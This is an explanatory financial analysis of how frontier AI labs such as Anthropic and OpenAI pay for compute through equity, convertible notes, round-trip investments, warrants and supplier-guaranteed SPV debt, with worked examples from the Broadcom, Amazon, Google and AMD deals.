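# Paying for AI compute with equity: does it get frontier labs around the limits on capital?

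## What limits a lab's spending on compute, and when paying in equity could change that

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable and sells access to them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the best-known examples outside the big technology groups. Both need compute, which is the chips, data centres and electric power used to train and run the models. Some of the firms that supply compute also invest in the labs that buy it (Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI was an early case), and labs now pay for part of their compute with equity, meaning shares in themselves or claims that can become shares. Such deals could let a lab grow faster than its cash would allow, depending on what was limiting its spending.

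### What the money buys

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) divide the industry into hardware vendors such as Nvidia and AMD, cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft that own data centres and rent out capacity, and labs. The groups overlap, since Google designs chips, rents out capacity and trains models. Here, a compute supplier is any firm that sells or leases chips or cloud capacity to a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their compute, which is one of their two largest costs, along with hiring researchers.

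A lab uses compute to train models and to run them. In training, the lab passes vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal parameters until its output improves. Running the model, called inference, means computing an answer to each request. The cost of inference rises with use, which normally brings in money, but the lab incurs the cost of training before the model's first sale, whether or not anyone buys. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1bn on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7bn on running its models, out of total expenses of $9.7bn.

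Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public, gives firmer figures for 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $8.945bn in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286bn. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost only $2.4bn. At least $6.5bn of the compute and infrastructure spending therefore went to something else, presumably mostly research and training.

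Frontier labs' spending on compute is growing very quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending at $433m for all of 2023 and nearly $10bn for the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. It spent about $16bn on cloud compute in 2025 and planned to spend $50bn in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

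Data centres are usually measured by the power they draw, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site, including chips, at $38bn. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" number for 2027. Ten more gigawatts at that price would cost $380bn. Because OpenAI rents, it would not have to raise all of that itself, but someone has to put up the money before the chips bring in any revenue.

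### Why the bill arrives before the revenue

Data-centre builders want assurance that a tenant will pay for the building, so labs sign take-or-pay commitments, which require them to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. Anthropic's prospectus lists seven large infrastructure contracts worth $630bn, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that the company cannot cancel about 70% of that ($441bn). An amended filing a week later put all its spending commitments at $895.4bn, most of it for compute. About $448bn falls due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*.

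Most of the revenue that is supposed to cover Anthropic's compute commitments is not guaranteed by contract. Roughly 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reported that, as of June, customers had contractually committed to only about $10.8bn of future purchases. That is about one dollar for every forty dollars of compute that Anthropic cannot cancel.

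Ordering too little compute is also expensive. Anthropic's compute bill rose to $9.9bn in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue, from 48% the quarter before. Of that, $5bn was for capacity under short-term commitments, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Anthropic said such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals and blamed it for most of a $567m operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue per dollar of compute rose from under 70 cents in late 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.72 in the third.

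A lab's own forecast of demand partly limits how much compute it buys. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the company was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players", and presented this as prudence. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that Anthropic underestimated demand and is likely to suffer for it. The third-quarter figures fit Kim's reading, though they would look very different if sales had stalled. Either way, a lab that orders less compute because it doubts its future sales is not necessarily short of capital.

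### The ways to pay

A lab's most obvious source of money is revenue. According to Tully, Anthropic's operations brought in about $3.45bn in the first half of 2026, after capital spending. That is less than a tenth of the up-front cost of one gigawatt of compute.

A lab can also sell shares for cash. Anthropic raised $65bn this way in May 2026. In November, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it proposed selling 801m new shares to the public at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56bn to $63bn before fees. Shareholders own part of the company and have no right to repayment if the money is lost.

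Lenders gain little if a lab does extremely well, so they look for steady payments and assets they can seize. A convertible note is a debt that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Amazon put $8.0bn into Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Amazon's accounts, as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

With a lease or a rental contract, somebody else buys the equipment and the lab pays to use it. In the simplest version, the lab pays a monthly bill. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic for $1.25bn a month, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). A more complex version uses a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for one transaction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) describes an SPV with $34.5bn of debt lined up to buy Google-designed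 AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps design and supply those chips, gave lenders a supplier guarantee, or backstop, on $30bn of the debt, promising to cover part of their losses if the lab stops paying.

The remaining way is to pay the supplier in shares. In the pure form, in-kind compute financing, the supplier provides compute in exchange for shares, or claims that can become shares, instead of cash. In a less direct form, the round-trip investment, the supplier invests cash in a lab that has committed to buy its compute. Amazon's April 2026 deal with Anthropic, as summarised in InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, is an example. Amazon agreed to invest $5bn immediately and up to $20bn more as Anthropic met certain milestones, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100bn on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Even the full $25bn would cover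 less than a quarter of that spending.

The later $20bn comes in milestone tranches, which the investor releases only when the lab meets a stated target, such as a level of revenue or an amount of capacity delivered. Some deals also include warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The company granting a warrant often releases it in steps as purchases or deliveries go ahead.

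A lab's capital constraint is the limit on how much compute it can pay for with what it earns and what investors and lenders will provide.

### The benchmark: shares for compute against shares for cash

Suppose a lab worth $90bn needs $10bn of compute. Assume for now that markets have no friction, so everyone agrees on what the lab is worth, compute has one price at which anyone can buy as much as they like, and deals cost nothing to arrange.

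A lab worth $90bn could sell $10bn of new shares to outside investors and spend the cash on compute. It would then be worth $100bn, and the new investors would own 10%. If it instead gave those shares to the supplier in exchange for the compute, it would again be worth $100bn, and the supplier would own 10%. Either way, the existing owners give up the same fraction and the lab trains on the same chips. A round-trip investment, in which the supplier invests $10bn in cash and the lab spends it on the supplier's compute, has the same result.

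Paying in shares doesn't necessarily let a lab buy more compute. It spares the lab a cash bill, but the lab could have raised that cash by selling shares to somebody else. Paying in shares also protects a lab that is afraid of owing money it may never earn, but the lab would get the same protection by selling shares and paying for the compute in advance.

The choice between selling shares for cash and paying a supplier in shares also matters little for a highly valued lab. Tully reported that Anthropic was expected to be worth $1.8tn to $2tn at its public listing. At the lower figure, selling $10bn of shares for cash would dilute existing owners by about 0.55%, so paying a supplier in shares instead could spare them very little dilution. A better price for its shares could matter a good deal to the $90bn lab.

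This is a simplification, because the two stakes may carry different rights. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, with the same economic rights as ordinary shares. A supplier that held 10% of a company through such shares would share in its value but have almost no say at shareholder meetings.

### Five frictions that could break the equivalence

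Paying in equity relaxes the capital constraint only where one of the assumptions above fails. That could plausibly happen in five ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

*The supplier values the stake more than outsiders do.* A supplier that invests in a lab gains from both its shares and the extra chips the lab buys as it grows, so it may accept a lower return on the shares. Suppose outsiders value the lab at $90bn and the supplier will value it at $115bn. For the same $10bn of compute, the lab then gives up 10 / (115 + 10), or 8% of the company, instead of 10%. This fits how suppliers have behaved. Epoch AI points out that Broadcom and Google both gain commercially as more of the chips they make together go into service, and both have used their own credit to support Anthropic's expansion.

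*The deal brings priority for scarce chips.* Cash is of limited use if the supplier has sold out. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry could not meet full demand even with record spending on data centres. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers, which are also its competitors, might "prioritize their own compute needs" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A supplier that owns part of the lab has some reason not to put its own needs first.

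Still, a lab can get some of the scarce compute by paying more. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so there was a great deal left for which they could outbid other users. Anthropic paid cash to rent compute from SpaceX, which owns a rival lab. When equity gets a lab a place in the queue that cash up front could not have bought, it eases a shortage of chips rather than a shortage of capital.

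*No outside buyer sets the price of the shares.* When a lab sells shares for cash, a buyer with no other interest in the deal decides what they are worth. In a swap, the lab and the supplier settle the prices of the shares and the compute together, and can set either one higher than a cash buyer would pay. Say the supplier accepts 10% of the lab for compute with a list price of $10bn that any cash customer could have had for $8bn. The announced value of the lab before the deal is $90bn. At the cash price, 10% of the lab is worth $8bn, which values the whole lab at $80bn after the deal and $72bn before it. The lab has gained a higher announced valuation but no extra compute. It gains compute only if the supplier pays more for the shares than an outsider would. A public listing leaves less room for inflated prices, since anyone can compare the terms with the market price.

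*The deal closes faster.* The lab can negotiate with one supplier instead of raising money and then buying compute separately. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and was still amending it on 17 November, so paying in equity could save several weeks, or months if the lab would otherwise have to start fundraising from scratch. The time saved matters only if the chips are ready. The capacity that Anthropic agreed with Google and Broadcom in April 2026 starts arriving in 2027, and signing sooner would not change that date by much. The SpaceX capacity, which Anthropic rented for cash, began arriving in the month the two companies signed.

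*Outside investors have reached their limit.* Paying for compute with equity would help most in this case, because the lab has no other buyer for its shares at a tolerable price. There were hints of this at OpenAI in April 2026, when Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported weaker demand for the company's shares after its heavy spending on compute.

Anthropic, by contrast, had raised $141bn and still had $131bn on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Epoch AI traced nearly $50bn of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9bn a year, and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for Anthropic today, although supplier guarantees support most of the debt, but it is less certain for later years. The $146.6bn of cash, short-term investments and available credit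 that Nolan reported for the end of September would cover about a third of the commitments due by the end of 2030, and the rest must come from revenue or new investors.

Suppliers can also fund only so much of a lab's compute. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A supplier whose capital spending exceeds its operating cash flow has to raise outside money too, from some of the same investors and lenders that the lab might have approached directly.

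### Four questions to ask of any deal

An analyst who has found a friction at work in a particular deal still has to establish what it changes. Four questions cover the ground:

- How much sooner does the lab get its compute than it would have by selling shares for cash, borrowing, or waiting for revenue?
- Does the deal weaken financial discipline, the pressure on a firm to justify its spending to people who lose money if the spending fails? If so, does that encourage racing, in which developers go faster or take less care over safety because they fear a rival will get ahead?
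- Which labs can get such terms, and which does the need for a willing supplier shut out of the frontier?
- How far does the deal tie the lab to its supplier, and what would it cost the lab to leave?

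## How to read a deal: what is paid, in what form, and when

An announcement that a supplier will put $42bn into a lab could mean several things. The lab might get $42bn in its bank account, or credit that it can use only to rent that supplier's chips, or a series of payments that depend on sales it has not yet made. Each has a different effect on how much compute the lab can buy, so an analyst has to establish the terms before judging what the deal does. Five questions cover most of what matters:

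1. Does cash change hands? It helps to ask whether the lab could pay its staff with what the supplier provides. If it could not, the supplier has given it credit for compute and nothing else. Such credit can still free cash for other uses, provided the lab would have bought that compute anyway.
2. Who owns the chips? A lab that buys chips can later sell them or borrow against them. A lab that leases them has only the right to use them, and somebody else has had to raise the money to build them.
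3. When does the lab issue shares, and at what price? Some labs hand over shares at signing and others promise them for later. If the contract fixes the price of those later shares today, the supplier gains from any rise in the meantime. If it uses the market price on the day, the supplier does not.
4. What releases each part? Headline figures usually include every part of a deal, however unlikely. A payment may depend on something the lab does (reaching a level of revenue), something the supplier does (delivering capacity) or the price of a share.
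5. What happens on default, when the lab fails to pay or breaks the contract in some other way? The supplier may be able to demand everything at once, and its own funding may stop at the same moment.

### Where to find the answers

Press releases leave out most of these details. On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had signed for "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help, starting in 2027. Six days earlier, Broadcom's agreement to accept up to $42bn of Anthropic's notes had taken effect. The public learned of that loan from Anthropic's prospectus, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story from 1 October.

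Broadcom gave no specific amounts in its April regulatory filing, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. Analysts at the bank Mizuho had estimated that Broadcom would earn $42bn of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2027. That figure coincidentally matches the ceiling on the notes, so the two are easy to confuse.

An announcement can also mislead readers about the conditions of a deal. Up to $20bn of Amazon's investment in Anthropic becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of Amazon's quarterly report. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, relaying CNBC, describes the same money as tied to "commercial milestones", which sounds like sales targets for Anthropic. Guarantees need similarly careful reading. When an SPV arranged $63bn to buy chips for Anthropic in October, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark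 $63 Billion* (2026) called Broadcom's backing of part of the debt "residual value support".

Company filings are better than announcements, but an analyst has to read both sides' documents. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its partners had filed that year and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Anthropic has committed about $11.6bn to Akamai, a cloud company, but its prospectus never mentions Akamai; the name comes from Akamai's filings. Broadcom named Anthropic in an April filing, then referred to it as "our customer" in its quarterly report.

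The contracts are the best source for a deal's conditions. US companies have to attach important contracts to a prospectus as exhibits. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the prospectus it published on 26 October, including five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but it blacked out large parts of them.

### Broadcom's notes: paying rent with debt

Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic is the purest case of in-kind compute financing in those exhibits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the agreement took effect on 31 March 2026 and lets Anthropic issue up to $42bn of notes to Broadcom. The notes can cover only the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom for leasing equipment, and Anthropic can never draw them as cash.

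A payment would work roughly as follows. When a quarter's fee falls due, Anthropic pays Broadcom with a note for the amount it would otherwise have sent in cash. The note earns interest, which Anthropic also doesn't pay in cash. Instead, at the end of each quarter, the interest is added to the principal, the sum Anthropic owes. Anthropic must eventually repay the debt unless the note turns into Anthropic shares first.

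Even a very large in-kind deal leaves most of the bill to be paid in cash. According to KSL, the notes could pay for about a third of a five-year, $125.2bn lease of TPU capacity, which leaves Anthropic to find $83.2bn elsewhere. Its public offering in November raised slightly less than that, $81.3bn, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

In April 2026, Anthropic also deposited cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more in certain circumstances. Analysts estimating how much cash the notes save should subtract whatever Anthropic has to keep in that account.

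Since Anthropic is leasing the equipment, it would normally own none of it at the end. Broadcom has to pay its own suppliers in cash long before it receives any from the notes. It may name a financing partner, which could solve this problem by taking over the notes and paying Broadcom for them. Broadcom would then get its money quickly, and Anthropic would owe its rent to a financial firm. The deal would look more like an ordinary loan that Anthropic can spend only on Broadcom's equipment.

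#### What the interest adds

Notes that Anthropic issues in normal conditions carry 9% annual interest, while those it issues during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On that description, a breach would raise the rate on new notes but not on older ones.

At 9% a year, a note grows by 2.25% each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1bn of rent with a note and left it outstanding for five years, the length of the lease, it would then owe:

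$1bn × (1 + 0.09/4)^20 = about $1.56bn

At 13%, the same note would grow by 3.25% a quarter:

$1bn × (1 + 0.13/4)^20 = about $1.90bn

The cost of the whole facility depends on when Anthropic uses it. Suppose it drew the $42bn in 20 quarterly parts of $2.1bn, all at 9%. It would owe about $52bn at the end of the fifth year. Now suppose the rent is a constant $6.3bn or so a quarter, and Anthropic pays all of it with notes until they run out. The notes would last just under seven quarters, and the debt would reach about $60bn by the end of the fifth year. Anthropic would keep much more cash in the first two years but owe about $8bn more at the end. The real figures will differ, partly because the rent will probably start low and rise as the chips arrive.

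It is hard to tell whether 9% is a good rate for Anthropic. Lenders usually accept lower interest in exchange for the right to convert their loan into shares, so 9% may not be generous if the supplier also gets that right. But the right is worth little if the conversion price is very high.

Broadcom has other reasons to lend. Reuters reported that Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027, and Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double from about $115bn in its 2027 financial year to $230bn in 2028. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom had to follow Nvidia, which has used its balance sheet to support its chip sales and planned to invest in OpenAI.

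#### What conversion could cost

How much the notes cost Anthropic's owners depends largely on the conversion price. Anthropic removed several conversion prices from the exhibits before filing them, but we can illustrate the possibilities using the $83 at which it sold shares to the public (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

Suppose that after five years the $1bn note has grown to $1.56bn and the share price has doubled to $166. Broadcom would get 18.8m shares worth $3.12bn if the contract had fixed the conversion price at $83, but 9.4m shares worth $1.56bn if the note converted at the market price. The $1bn of rent would cost the other shareholders twice as much with the fixed price.

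Anthropic could instead have sold $1bn of shares at $83, about 12m shares, and paid the rent in cash. A note that converts at the market price five years later requires fewer shares if the price has risen above about $130, or by more than 9.3% a year. A lab that expects its shares to rise faster than the interest on its debt has a reason to postpone issuing them. If the shares rise more slowly, or fall, it will issue more of them than if it had sold them at the start.

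#### What had happened by November 2026

Anthropic had used none of the Broadcom notes by 30 September, when, according to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon held every outstanding Anthropic note. Anthropic also said in its prospectus that it did not expect to sell any Broadcom notes before its public offering. This makes sense because the capacity it announced in April does not start arriving until 2027. The notes had therefore paid for no compute before the offering, though they may have made it easier for Anthropic to commit to the lease.

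Anthropic has also warned investors that certain failures to pay or perform could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately and, at the same time, limit its use of the $42bn to cover them. Yet the contract also sets a rate of 13% on notes that Anthropic issues during a breach. It seems that Anthropic could keep paying in notes through some breaches, at this higher rate, but that more serious breaches would stop it from using notes just when the lease obligations came due. The $42bn is therefore not a reliable emergency reserve.

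### Amazon: cash, with more to come as it delivers compute

Amazon's round-trip investment in Anthropic had reached $18bn by 30 June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon put $8bn into convertible notes and $10bn into non-voting preferred shares, which usually rank ahead of ordinary shares if a company fails. It bought the shares in two funding rounds, Series G and Series H, spending $5bn in each.

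Of the $25bn that Amazon announced in April, it invested $5bn at once and another $5n through its Series H purchase. The Series H purchase counted towards a facility with a limit of $20bn, under which Amazon could still invest $15bn. Anthropic's prospectus puts the company's ten-year commitment to Amazon's cloud at $110bn or more.

The remaining $15bn becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Anthropic has until May 2029 to use the facility, which ends 30 months after its stock-market listing on 19 November 2026. Amazon now gets ordinary shares for its money, rather than the convertible notes it would have received before the listing.

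Tying money to deliveries suits a lab that has to pay for capacity as it comes online. If Amazon delivers late, Anthropic gets the money late, but presumably the bill comes late too. But Amazon partly controls the timing, and Anthropic cannot get the money sooner by doing well.

Amazon appears to have paid a fair market price for its latest shares. The Series H round raised $65bn, much of it presumably from investors with no chips to sell. These investors paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later ten-for-one split. If Amazon paid the same, its $5bn bought about 85m shares, which were worth about $7bn at the public offering price six months later.

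Amazon's older notes show how expensive it can be to promise shares for later. Amazon paid at most $8bn for the notes it still held on 30 September, and valued them at $146.2bn on that date. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that Anthropic recorded the same notes at $130.5bn on the same day. Some difference is normal because Anthropic's creditworthiness affects the value of what it owes, but neither company has explained the $15.7bn gap.

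As the notes rose in value, Anthropic had to record the increase as a cost, which came to $94.3bn in the first nine months of 2026. None of that was cash, so counting it as spending would give a badly distorted picture of the company. But the cost does reflect a real transfer to Amazon from Anthropic's other owners, who will hold a smaller part of the company than if Anthropic had raised the same money later at a higher price.

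The contract caps Amazon's ownership at 12%, but the cap evidently does not cover Amazon's preferred shares and notes together. Cape Fear's per-share figures imply that the preferred shares stand for about 1.64bn ordinary shares and the notes for another 1.84bn. The Series H round valued Anthropic at about $965bn, which at $58.90 a share implies roughly 16.4bn shares in all. On this rough count, the preferred shares amount to 10% of the company and the notes to another 11%. The cap may apply only to shares that Anthropic has issued, in which case it could limit how quickly Amazon converts its notes.

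### Google: money that depends on revenue

Google's contract lets it make $30bn of funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets, according to Rijo. Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121.3bn with Google, so the full $30bn would cover roughly a quarter of that, much as in Amazon's deal. Google's ownership cap is slightly higher than Amazon's, at 14.99%.

Funding tied to revenue targets does less to protect a lab's expansion than funding tied to delivery milestones, because it can stop in a downturn. Suppose Anthropic's customers cut back sharply in 2028. Anthropic would still owe its take-or-pay commitments, and Amazon's money would keep arriving as long as Amazon kept delivering. But if Anthropic missed its revenue targets, Google could withhold its funding just when Anthropic most needed it. In a boom, Google's money would arrive on time, but Anthropic could probably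 raise cash from other investors anyway.

In March 2026, Google also obtained an option to buy up to $10bn of Anthropic's non-voting shares at the public offering price. Any purchase reduces what remains of Google's financing facility (presumably the same $30bn) by an equal amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). If Google used the option in full, the total would still be $30bn, but Anthropic would get $10bn of it straight away, whatever its later revenue. Google had not used the option when Anthropic updated its prospectus on 2 November.

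At $83 a share, $10bn buys about 120m shares. Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50, so a full purchase would then have been worth about $13.4bn, a paper gain of $3.4bn. The lack of votes should not reduce the shares' value by much, because they generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The option could give Google a large block of shares at a price many other buyers would have liked to pay, and part of that benefit may be compensation for the rest of the deal. An analyst who looked only at the price per share would miss this. Investors in the public offering set that price, so the option can't be used to inflate Anthropic's valuation.

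### AMD: shares that go to the customer

In its October 2025 deal with OpenAI, AMD gave equity to its customer, whereas the supplier usually receives it. OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160m AMD shares for one cent each. AMD releases the warrants in stages as OpenAI's deployment grows from one gigawatt to six and as AMD's share price passes a series of targets, the last of which is $600.

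The warrants work like a rebate. OpenAI or its partners still have to pay for the chips, but if OpenAI earns all the warrants, it will also own shares worth up to $96bn at the final target price. AMD's shareholders bear the dilution, and OpenAI gives up none of its own equity. If OpenAI stops deploying chips, it stops earning warrants.

Most of the benefit comes late. OpenAI gets nothing from the warrants until the first gigawatt is in place, so they do little to help it pay for that gigawatt. They could help with later ones if OpenAI sells the shares or borrows against them. The warrants are worth most if AMD's share price rises sharply, which will probably happen only if demand for AI chips stays strong. OpenAI would therefore get the smallest rebate when it was most short of money.

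AMD may also take a $5bn stake in Anthropic, which would be a more conventional deal. Anthropic already lists AMD's chips among its hardware. If AMD pays cash for the stake and Anthropic commits to buying more of its chips, the deal will be another round-trip investment. If AMD pays for the shares with chips, the deal will be in the same category as Broadcom's notes.

### Sorting the deals

| Deal | Type | What the supplier provides | What the supplier gets | What releases it |
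|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom and Anthropic: notes of up to $42bn | In-kind payment | Use of its equipment | Notes at 9% or 13%, convertible into shares | Lease fees falling due |
| Amazon and Anthropic: $10bn of shares in 2026 | Round-trip investment | Cash | Non-voting preferred shares | Nothing more; Amazon has paid |
| Amazon and Anthropic: $15bn left in a facility | Round-trip investment | Cash | Ordinary shares, now that Anthropic has listed | Amazon's deliveries of compute |
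| Google and Anthropic: up to $30bn | Round-trip investment | Cash | A stake, capped at 14.99% | Anthropic's revenue |
| Google and Anthropic: option on up to $10bn of shares | Round-trip investment | Cash | Non-voting shares at the offering price | Google's decision to buy |
| AMD and Anthropic: possible $5bn stake | Round-trip investment, if AMD pays cash | Cash | Shares | AMD's decision to invest |
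| AMD and OpenAI: warrants on up to 160m AMD shares | Customer warrants | Chips, and its own shares | Payment for its chips | Deployment of chips, and AMD's share price |

In-kind payment and round-trip investment are sometimes hard to tell apart. Amazon's facility pays out as Amazon delivers compute, so Anthropic may send much of the cash straight back to pay for that compute, which would be close to paying Amazon in shares. Still, Anthropic has more freedom with Amazon's money than with a Broadcom note, which it can use only to pay Broadcom. It could spend Amazon's money on salaries or another supplier's chips and pay Amazon out of revenue.

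Redactions limit how far an outsider can take any of this. US rules let a company leave out contract terms that it treats as confidential and not material, meaning not important to investors. Rijo lists several terms that Anthropic withheld on this basis:

- Conversion prices. Without them, nobody outside the deals can work out how many shares a convertible note will eventually cost.
- The revenue targets for Google's money. If they are close to what Anthropic already earns, the $30bn is almost as good as cash. If they assume several more years of very fast growth, Anthropic may never see much of it.
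- The units of capacity that unlock Amazon's money. These would show how much of the $15bn is likely to arrive before May 2029.
- The price of each pod, a large group of chips that a lab buys or rents as a unit. An outsider needs this to tell whether Anthropic pays more for compute than a customer with cash would.

Some of these gaps should narrow. As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish quarterly accounts, which should show how much it owes on the notes and how many shares it has issued. Once Broadcom converts its first notes, an analyst may be able to estimate the conversion price by dividing the drop in debt by the number of new shares. The price of a pod will be harder to work out, because Anthropic can report its compute spending as a single total.

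## How to find who bears the loss when suppliers guarantee the debt

Banks, insurers and investment funds now provide the largest sums for Anthropic's compute. Amazon invested $10bn in cash in Anthropic in 2026, and Google may invest up to $30bn. These lenders have arranged about $113bn: $34.5bn for chips in June, $63bn for chips in October, and $15.2bn for data centres. They lend to companies that own the chips or the buildings, and those companies depend on Anthropic's payments to repay the debt.

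Lenders have far more money than suppliers. Apollo and Blackstone, the investment firms behind the June deal, together manage about $2.4tn. But Anthropic has no long record of steady cash flow, so lenders would normally charge it a high rate or lend it less. A guarantee from a supplier with a strong credit record can lower the rate or increase the loan, and the supplier pays nothing unless the lab stops paying.

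Guaranteeing the debt and accepting equity both let a lab get chips before it can afford to buy them, because the supplier takes on some of the risk that the lab will fail. A supplier that accepts shares for $10bn of chips gets no cash for them. It loses money if the lab fails and makes money if the lab's value rises. A supplier that guarantees a $10bn loan for the same chips gets its cash on delivery. It still loses money if the lab fails, but it owns no part of the lab, so it gains from the lab's success only by selling more chips. With a guarantee, the lab's owners avoid dilution, but the lab owes rent whether or not its revenue holds up.

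### Following the money

The $34.5bn deal works as follows:

1. Anthropic commits to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. Atlas SP Partners, a part of Apollo, sets up an SPV and raises debt and equity for it, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*.
3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks of chips arrive. Epoch AI expected them to have paid out about $24bn by summer 2027.
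4. The SPV buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic.
5. Anthropic pays rent, and the SPV uses it to pay interest and repay the lenders.
6. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what the SPV still owes to the lenders it has guaranteed, up to a limit.

Releasing the money in stages protects the lenders, because the SPV never owes much more than it has spent on chips they could seize.

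The debt appears in the SPV's accounts, so an analyst who looks only at Anthropic's borrowing will miss it. Anthropic records a liability for each lease when the lease starts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4bn of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2bn six months earlier. Anthropic itself spent $482m on property and equipment in those six months.

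The best place to look for a guarantee is the guarantor's accounts. US accounting rules require a guarantor to disclose the most it could have to pay, before subtracting anything it might recover. Press reports in May put Broadcom's guarantee at $30bn to $31bn and said the exact limit was undisclosed. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, found a limit of $29bn in Broadcom's June quarterly report.

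### The $34.5bn deal, layer by layer

The SPV split its debt into three tranches, each giving its lenders a different claim on the SPV's money. Investors also put in about $800m of equity.

| Layer | Amount | Annual interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior debt) | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 (senior debt) | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior debt) | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |
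| Equity | About $0.8bn | None | No |

If the SPV runs short of money, the equity investors lose first and the B lenders second. Broadcom then covers losses that would otherwise reach the A1 and A2 lenders, up to a total of $29bn.

One firm can have money in several layers. Apollo holds the equity and also buys senior debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. About half of the debt went to investors other than Apollo and Blackstone, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Communications Today.

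The Paypers describes Broadcom as covering interest payments, but the guarantee's $29bn limit makes sense only if Broadcom also covers principal. Five years of interest on $30bn at 5.75% comes to about $8.6bn, even if the SPV repays no principal in that time.

#### What the guarantee is worth

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, or $660m a year on $24bn of debt. The A2 lenders have both Broadcom's guarantee and the right to be repaid before the B lenders. The gap reflects both advantages, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on what the guarantee is worth to lenders.

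Suppose lenders would have accepted 7% for senior debt with no guarantee. Ranking ahead of the B lenders would then account for 1.5 percentage points of the gap and the guarantee for 1.25 points, or $300m a year on the A2 debt. The SPV sold no senior debt without a guarantee, so outsiders can't observe the true split.

The guarantee could still be worth more than $660m a year to Anthropic. The SPV needed only $4.5bn from lenders willing to rely on Anthropic and its chips alone. Without Broadcom's guarantee, it would have needed $34.5bn from such lenders, who might have charged more than 8.5% or refused to lend that much.

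#### If Anthropic stopped paying

Each party's potential loss depends on the chips' resale price. Cape Fear Advisors found no resale value in any of the companies' filings, so an analyst has to assume one.

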